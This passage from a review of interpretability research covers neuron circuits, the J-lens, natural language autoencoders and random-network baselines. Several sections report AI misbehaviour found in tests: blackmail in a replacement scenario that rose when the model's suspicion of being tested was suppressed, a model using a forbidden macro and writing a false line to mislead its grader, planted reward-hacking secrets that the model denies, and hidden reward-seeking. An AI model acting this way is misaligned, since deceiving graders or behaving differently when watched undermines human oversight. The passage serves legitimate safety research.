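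About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, as good as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier studies had found neurons much worse, partly because they measured the MLP's output, which mixes all its neurons together, rather than the individual neurons. Circuits made from that output need about 100 times as many parts. Arora and colleagues also used a more accurate way to estimate each neuron's influence. In a second task, where the model is given a city and must name its state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that map the city to its state. Steering those neurons changed the answer.

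This is a strong case against training an SAE just to get small circuits. But choosing between "is" and "are" is a simple decision that linguists understand well. Knowing which 200 neurons control that choice does not mean we can explain why a model misleads a user, because nobody could write 300 pairs of matching sentences to find the circuit for that.

The number of neurons involved in ordinary text is much larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's limit of 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of ordinary, single-MLP models. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase was about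 sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite, though those families covered a narrower range of sizes.

Inneratom-ai also questions the figure for the model that Goodfire tested. Goodfire left untouched the one expert that processes every token, and counting its neurons raises the share that the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. If researchers rank all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, the model needs 12%. Even the 2.9% limit is looser than it sounds, because a small increase in loss can undo a lot of training in a good model, as Bushnaq argued about SAEs.

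So a researcher could have an accurate label for every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 and still have about 286,000 labels to consider for each token. This helps explain why Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center can say that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models, while Cammarata says that most neurons are readable. Hilton is describing the whole computation, and Cammarata is describing its parts. Accurate labels are useful, but they don't explain how the neurons work together.

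Hilton made that estimate in response to the essay, which he thinks gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. *Media Monitor* lists other objections from the MIT Technology Review report. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

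Potts's complaint was fairer in October than it is now, because the November papers tested some of the claims in detail. Nanda's has held up better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found much the same about SAE features. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that somebody had deliberately hidden in a model. They also have advantages over an SAE, since they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

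Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures, though it predicts that at least some techniques will. A looped model would run the same neuron several times for each token, so a description of that neuron would have to be accurate on every pass, including later passes that take the results of earlier ones as input.

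## Translating activations into words

Neurons and SAE features don't come with names, so a person or another model has to look at examples and propose a name for each. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation into words directly. The J-lens produces a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a few short paragraphs. Both are much easier to read than a list of numbered features, but a translation can be easy to read and still be wrong.

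### From the logit lens to the J-lens

A language model uses a grid of weights, *W_U*, to convert its final activation, a list of numbers, into a score for every token. The logit lens, an older method, applies the same grid to an activation from partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well in late layers, because each layer only adds a correction to the activation, so a late activation is already close to the final one. It works badly in earlier layers, where the model may represent a word along a different direction from the one it uses at the end.

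Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the change of direction with a Jacobian, which is a table of sensitivities. Each entry records how much one number in the final list changes when somebody nudges one number in the earlier list:

J_ij = change in final number i ÷ tiny change in earlier number j

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the rows of the Jacobian were (1, 2) and (0, 1). Raising the second earlier number by 0.01 would raise the first final number by 0.02 and the second by 0.01. If the model scores "spider" by the first final number alone, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0) at the end of the network but (1, 2) at the earlier layer. For the earlier activation (1, 3), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1. The Jacobian gives 1 + (2 × 3) = 7, because it includes the second number's effect,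 through the later layers, on the first final number.

In a real network, the sensitivities change with the context. Strengthening a model's representation of France makes "Paris" likelier in a sentence about capitals and "euro" likelier in one about money. With invented numbers, the effects might look like this:

| Context | Effect on "France" | Effect on "Paris" | Effect on "euro" |
|---|---|---|---|
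| A question about capitals | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A question about currencies | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A travel story | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

"France" comes first on average, although another word wins in two of the three contexts. Averaging keeps the general tendency to mention a concept and dilutes the particular uses. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 prompts, and over every pair of a token *t* and a token *t′* at the same position or later:

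J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the activation at layer ℓ and token *t*. Each row of *W_U* *J_ℓ* is the J-lens vector for one token in the vocabulary. Adding that vector to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to output the token now or later. To read an activation, researchers take its dot product with every J-lens vector and list the tokens that score highest.

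An earlier fix, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's final output. When a model is partway through a problem, the tuned lens tends to give the answer instead of the step the model has reached. Neel Nanda's explanation, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, is that a trained map learns whatever usually follows from a concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian instead measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing.

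In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, they show only the next word. The interesting results come from the layers in between, about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

### A spider that nobody mentions

When Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether Sonnet uses "spider" to reach its answer, Gurnee and colleagues measured the activation's strength along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", then exchanged the two strengths. If "spider" were (1, 0, 0) and "ant" were (0, 1, 0), the activation (5, 1, 2) would become (1, 5, 2). After the swap, Sonnet answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

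Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" vector might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, at different depths. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the hidden step before it has worked out the answer.

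Some problems have more than one hidden step. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the J-lens list first, then 42 a few layers later, and finally 49. An attribution graph would try to show how the model got from each number to the next. The J-lens shows only the numbers, but it doesn't require training a transcoder or labelling features.

The same edit can change the answers to several questions. After the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Sonnet gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese and the continent as Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents this as evidence that many processes use one shared representation. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap made the correct new answer rank first only 76 times, or 101 times at double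 strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Sonnet may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or along directions that don't match the words for them.

### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

Instructions can also make a topic appear in these readings. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange", along with "thinking" and "imagery". When they told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In both cases, Sonnet output only the sentence about the painting.

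Telling the model to ignore a topic made the topic appear less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than not mentioning it at all. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people who try not to think about a white bear. When the model was told to avoid a thought, "damn" appeared near the top of the list at some point in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before it was trained to be an assistant. The word could be Claude's reaction to its own lapse, but the researchers call that reading speculative because they didn't show that the lapse caused the word to appear. The instruction alone might have caused it.

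### A small part of the activation with large effects

The vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so there are many ways to write any activation as a mixture of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a mixture of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each with a positive strength. The J-lens vectors resemble an SAE's dictionary in which every entry already has a label.

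At any layer, the J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. Its influence is much larger than that. In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped its choice for another item and checked whether the new item reached the model's five likeliest answers. They also repeated the questions with hidden steps. This time they built directions for the concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations, and split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder:

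| What they swapped | New item in the top five | Answer changed on hidden-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6–7% of the directions' variance in the first test and 10–15% in the second. On the hidden-step questions, the remainder worked mostly by putting the concept back into the J-space at later layers. When the researchers blocked that route, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

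The researchers then removed part of the J-space. At each token, across a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to output. Anthropic's summary overstates this as deleting the J-space entirely. Even with the widest band, Sonnet could still judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, and it became worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

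A model can also use information without using the J-space representation of it. The researchers gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and replaced the J-space representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked, Sonnet said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish. In another test, Sonnet wrapped lines of text at the right width, which requires keeping track of their length. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was.

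### Whether the J-space is a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results through global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, where many of those processes can use it. "Conscious" here means available for reasoning, report and control, which philosophers call access consciousness. This definition leaves open whether there is any subjective experience.

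Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. They were particularly struck that the structure emerged from training without anyone designing it. Their praise is slightly weaker evidence because the paper extends their own theory to a new kind of system, but they also list several ways in which the comparison fails or remains unproven.

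Ignition is the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the brain's workspace. After Dehaene and Naccache asked about it, Anthropic added an experiment that fed Sonnet a mixture of two country names. When the mixture was 60% one country and 40% the other, the early layers represented roughly that blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, the activation was close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this looks like a sharp transition, but still say that ignition has not been fully demonstrated.

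Another difference is that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, whereas human working memory holds three or four items. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because several words can belong to one idea. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. The brain's workspace also depends on loops of activity that can sustain a thought, while an ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so any sense of self it had would be very different from ours.

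Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can combine. The first is that some representations are unusually available for reasoning and report, the second is that they form a single connected stream, and the third is that this stream coordinates specialised modules as the theory describes. The researchers find strong evidence for the first claim, suggestive evidence for the second and little evidence for the modules. They point out that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says later, so we should expect those directions to have wide effects even if they work through separate mechanisms.

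Removing J-lens vectors also changed how Sonnet described experience. When asked about its stream of consciousness, it still wrote fluently but sounded more detached and mechanical. Its description of a person waiting for bad news changed in the same way. So the J-space helps produce this sort of language whether it describes Claude or a person, which makes the result poor evidence that Claude has experiences of its own.

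### What an outside team could repeat

Nanda has no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain, but he is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens can partly read it. With two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he tested this on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. They computed the average from only 25 short prompts.

Nanda says the core claims held up, but the detailed results were mixed. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what Qwen reported, and instructions to hold a topic in mind worked moderately well. Tests with words in different languages succeeded, but tests of planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic failed. On factual questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy, that Qwen is less capable than Claude,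 or that his team made mistakes. For now, the evidence for silent multi-step reasoning is much better for Claude than for other models.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction of their account, that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. They took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to pause and reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which discussed principles such as honesty. They then tested it without the question, on transcripts in which an AI had faked a software bug and now had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fake as real. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22. Nanda likes the technique but thinks other theories of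 how models work could have suggested it too.

### Blackmail and the suspicion of a test

The final version of Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in 180 runs of the scenario in which an executive plans to replace it. As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet then wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs.

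So the model's good behaviour depended partly on suspecting a test, though it still refused to blackmail in the large majority of runs. Nanda offers what he calls the boring explanation, which is that removing the vector for "fictional" makes the model less likely to write that word, and a model that never writes that a scenario is fictional may reason its way to a different decision. Even if that explains the whole effect, a tester would still want to know that 7% of runs can end in blackmail. The explanation would matter more to someone using the result to show that the model's silent suspicion, rather than its written reasoning, had been holding it back.

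The J-lens also detected a secret in a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that grade AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. When a user asked "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 J-lens readings at the start of the answer. They never appeared in a model without the secret, and the logit lens found neither word in the model that had it. But nobody trains a commercial model so intensively on one secret, and a model trained that way may represent its secret far more often than another model would represent a bad habit it learned by chance.

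### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A list containing "reward" and "bias" doesn't show how the two are related. In May 2026, two months before the J-lens, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described a method that explains activations in whole sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. An SAE passes an activation through a short list of features, while an NLA passes it through a piece of English. The training loss is the reconstruction error:

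loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

Here *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. To judge the result, the researchers compare this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

share explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of |h − average activation|²)

If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the NLA's error were 3, the NLA would explain 0.7 of the variance. The trained NLAs explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of it.

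The two copies learn together. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. Training makes the more successful descriptions more likely and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them. Nothing in this process rewards a description for being true or readable, so gibberish would score just as well if the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from it. In some runs in early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the score improved.

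The researchers prevent a hidden code mainly by starting both copies on ordinary English. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and summarise what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the verbalizer to produce those summaries from the activations. They also penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

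### Rabbits, Russian and a false flag

Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends a couplet with "rabbit" when the first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

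Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model went on to reply in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is much stronger support for an NLA than a plausible description alone, because the description led the researchers to something they could check.

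A case from tests of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to judge. The model had to complete a task without using macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its work. It wrote no explanation, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. Although the false line is visible in the output, the evidence for the motive comes from the verbalizer, which might have detected a false statement in the activation and supplied the obvious reason for it.

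Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to test this kind of claim in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a note elsewhere in the prompt that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steering the model with the difference made it give odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not specify which number to choose. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Claude.

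Researchers also use NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and Anthropic's published rates for Mythos Preview came from translations of this kind. For Opus 4.6, the researchers read NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 standard tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. Making the questions more realistic tended to lower the rate. But in the blackmail scenario, the NLA descriptions showed less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. These rates are much more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model suspects one.

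### Invented details

The descriptions often contain details that aren't in the text. In the couplet example, one description included an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that wasn't in the prompt. Another description, for a passage about Korean historical records, included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Mistakes like these are easy to catch because the researchers have the original text. When they checked many descriptions against the text, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. Claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for repeated themes and distrusting isolated details.

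Nobody can check a claim about a model's motives in the same way. Repetition of such a claim is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same verbalizer reads similar activations at each token and could make the same mistake every time. More training improved the reconstructions, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got worse. The reconstructor can help a little, since deleting a true claim usually damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

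The researchers also tested NLAs on a model with the same kind of planted secret as before. They trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws in the programs that grade AI answers. The model learned to exploit most of these flaws and to deny doing so. AI agents investigating the model with an NLA could discover that it had learned about the flaws, even without seeing its training data, but agents with an SAE instead could not do so reliably.

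But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so it had also learned about the fictional study. When it named the study, it might have been reading the activation or drawing on its own memory. This ambiguity may not matter to an auditor trying to uncover a secret, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to find out whether the model was using the secret at that moment.

The amount of computation required also limits the method. At about 500 tokens per description, translating every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens of text. Training an NLA for the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Once somebody has computed the average, a J-lens needs only one multiplication per layer, so it is more practical for scanning many conversations.

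### Models that answer questions about activations

An NLA's description may leave out what a researcher wants to know. Activation oracles avoid this problem by answering questions, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" To train an oracle, researchers use activations for which they already know the answer. For example, a user might tell a model to bring up quantum mechanics in its next reply. The researchers give the oracle an activation from that conversation, but not the instruction, and train it to say what the model will talk about.

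Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built several oracles and found two weaknesses. Rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's test score by ten percentage points. The oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. When asked why a model had given a certain answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a theory about memorable brand names. The team used a simple training method with a single set of questions, so better-trained oracles may do better.

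A question also hints at what the researcher suspects. In the loan case, an auditor could ask whether the model had considered the applicant's gender. If the oracle's training had linked such questions with biased decisions, it might answer yes without detecting anything in the activation. An NLA is given no question, so a mention of gender in its output would be better evidence, though the lack of one would mean little. Starting an oracle from a trained NLA improved it, but a method that takes less compute, which first trains the oracle to reproduce the text just before the activation, often worked about as well.

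### What the words leave out

The J-lens has no vector for any concept that takes more than one token to name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The lens also produces only a list of words, without the relations between them. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could mean that a dog bit a man or that a man bit a dog. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to build vectors for whole phrases, but a set of phrases would still not show who did what to whom.

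What the J-lens can find therefore depends partly on how a company divides text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda's team found that these tokens appeared when the model processed puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences, and that steering against them made Qwen less likely to detect a pun. An English-language model may well do something similar, but the J-lens can't show this if the model has no single token for the phrase.

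Most of an activation lies outside the J-space, and a model can act on information that never enters it, as the example of line lengths shows. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could work the same way if training had made it automatic enough. This is a more serious problem for monitoring than the missing phrases. A model might turn down one kind of applicant slightly more often without using its J-space, though it would probably need the J-space to devise a new fraud in several steps without writing them out.

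The imaginary biopsy program is even harder to translate, because no word exists for the texture it detects. A J-lens would list whichever words the texture made more likely, perhaps "tumour" or "abnormal", or words that made no sense to anyone. Some real readings make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something meaningful that people fail to recognise. A reader who sees a meaningless list can at least tell that the translation has failed.

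An NLA gives no such warning, since it has learned to write fluent English about any activation. It might describe the texture as "subtle irregularity in the tissue". If the reconstructor had learned to associate that phrase with the right activation, the description would score well, and a paraphrase such as "slight unevenness" probably would too. A radiologist would read the phrase in its usual sense and look for an irregularity that people can see. The tests for hidden codes wouldn't catch this, because the words would be ordinary and only their meaning would have changed. The description might also omit the texture, since NLAs fail to explain 20% to 40% of the variance.

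Neither method describes the computation that leads from one activation to the next. Hao proposes a variation on the NLA that would try to explain in words what happens between two layers (*Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*), but it is at an early stage.

Both methods also depend on models still representing much of their work in terms close to human language. Nanda warns that this could change in models trained to reason at length in neuralese. A J-lens would then probably show more nonsense. An NLA might explain less of the variance, which its developers could measure, but its descriptions would still be in English.

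## Testing whether a reading is true

A description of an activation can be fluent and plausible but wrong, and readers tend to accept one that fits what they already expect. Anthropic's researchers did this when they first labelled one of Haiku's arithmetic features. They were able to correct the label by checking every two-digit sum. For most features, nobody can check every case, so researchers need other ways to test whether a reading is true.

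### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis method that was standard at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the task. The method separately tests each of the thousands of small volumes in a brain scan. If every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false alarms. To show what could go wrong, the researchers had left out the correction for running so many tests.

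*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same experiment on a language model. The researchers took BERT, a Google model from 2018, and replaced all its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for patterns in the activations that matched whether a review was positive. Several patterns passed the usual significance test, and a probe could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

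Correcting for the number of tests removes the stray patterns, but it doesn't explain why probes work on random networks. A random network starts with the same list of numbers for "dreadful" each time the word appears. The layers scramble that list without erasing it. The activations therefore still carry information that came only from the text, and a probe can use it to learn which scrambled pattern goes with bad reviews.

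Guessing is therefore too easy a baseline. The paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random copies of the same design:

p = (1 + random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + all random copies)

If 7 of 100 random copies matched the trained network, *p* would be 8 ÷ 101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. With 20 copies, *p* can still be as low as 1 ÷ 21 (0.048), so the test need not take much computation.

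Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on random copies of the model. Part-of-speech probes did better on the trained model than on the copies only in the middle layers. BERT may still represent sentiment, but the success of the sentiment probes was not evidence that it does.

The choice of baseline also matters. Earlier research found that probes could recover a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations, which suggested that the model had built a map of the world. *Dead Salmons* repeated this test on a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised its layers but kept the trained table that turns tokens into numbers. A probe on the table alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved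 on the table slightly. So the model does learn some geography in its layers, but much of the information the probe recovers is already in the table.

### Readable features in networks that learned nothing

The same check raises a problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced each grid of weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on the random models the same way as on the trained ones.

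A language model wrote a description of each of 100 features per SAE. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave every token a new random list of numbers each time it appeared. Scores for those SAEs were close to chance.

The descriptions of the random models' features weren't false. Many of these features responded to a single token, and "responds to the word *bank*" is both easy to write and accurate. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which shows how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

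entropy = −Σ p(token) × log₂ p(token)

Here *p* is the share of the feature's activity that falls on each token. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. Entropy stayed lower in the random models.

A high score for readability can therefore come from the text alone. The test is more useful in small models, where the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model also found a clear difference. In larger models, anyone who cites readable features as evidence of learned concepts should show that a random copy doesn't produce the same kind of features.

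### Two circuits for one behaviour

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show that the trained network has learned something, but several incompatible accounts of what it learned may still fit the evidence. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable.

*Dead Salmons* gives a very small example, which we can turn into a loan program. The input *X* is 1 if an applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*. The program refuses the loan if either of them is 1:

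A = X,  B = X,  refusal = A or B

One researcher removes *B* by setting it to 0, finds that every decision stays the same, and reports that the circuit is *A*. Another removes *A* and reports that the circuit is *B*. Both circuits reproduce the program's decisions perfectly. Choosing the simpler one doesn't help, because each has one part. A researcher who removed only *A* might conclude that the program doesn't use it.

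A different experiment settles the matter. Instead of removing a part, the researcher sets it to 1 for an applicant who has never missed a payment:

| Experiment | Real program | "Only A" predicts | "Only B" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| X = 0 | approve | approve | approve |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | refuse | approve | refuse |

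Only an account that includes both parts gets all four rows right. The experiment to run is obvious in a program this small, but in a large network, backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which experiment will expose them.

### Counting the alternatives

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations of networks small enough to search completely. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They found 85 circuits inside it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could stand for steps in a logical formula in about 536 ways, which made 45,543 explanations in total.

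They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different formulas for XOR and looking for each inside the network. Both passed the field's strictest test, in which researchers swap values between runs and check that the network and the formula respond alike. The two formulas fitted the network in 159 ways in total.

As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These counts somewhat overstate how much the explanations disagree, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. But the two formulas for XOR are different procedures, so some of the disagreement is real.

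These are toy networks, and nobody can count every circuit in a language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a manageable version of the question. Goodfire's essay on readable neurons had described a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B answered with "Scar", but with "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. Yavuz didn't have those 18 neurons, but selected groups of 12 in three much smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group on similar two-step questions.

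Overwriting the whole group with activations from the first step of the question ("Who is the main character?") usually pushed the model towards the intermediate answer, but the full group was seldom necessary. In the smallest Qwen model tested on *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough. Across the three models, the whole group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure of its answer. The claim "These 18 neurons make the model say Scar" may therefore be true in the same way as "*A* makes the program refuse loans".

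### When the difference matters

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which account we use. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues note that one could similarly accept more than one explanation of a neural network. Someone who only wants to know which applicants the loan program will refuse can use either one-part account.

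An engineer told to stop the program from penalising missed payments can't do it. If the engineer believes the circuit is *A* and deletes *A*, the program's behaviour doesn't change. The choice between rival accounts also matters when they lead to different predictions about new inputs, as the clock and pizza formulas do about which sums a network will answer with low confidence.

The difference matters as well when somebody has to sign the explanation. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same tools would file the same thing. The test case was GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale ran the search for a circuit with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software,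 and a program turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how many of the model's components it involves. The measure of disagreement is simple:

flip rate = pairs of analyses with different statements ÷ all pairs

The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that disagree. If six analysts located a behaviour in the early layers and four in the late ones, 24 of the 45 pairs would disagree, a flip rate of 53%. Among the 7,561 analyses that produced a circuit, the rate was 73.2%. The two most common statements were that the behaviour was in early layers and that it was in late layers. Mahale suggests accepting such evidence only if the most common statement accounts for at least 80% of analyses, or more under a stricter standard, but here it accounted for 41%.

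Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers the method identified as responsible, the flip rate fell to 27%. That is lower than the 38% for random circuits, so the method does better than chance, but it is still a poor basis for a legal document.

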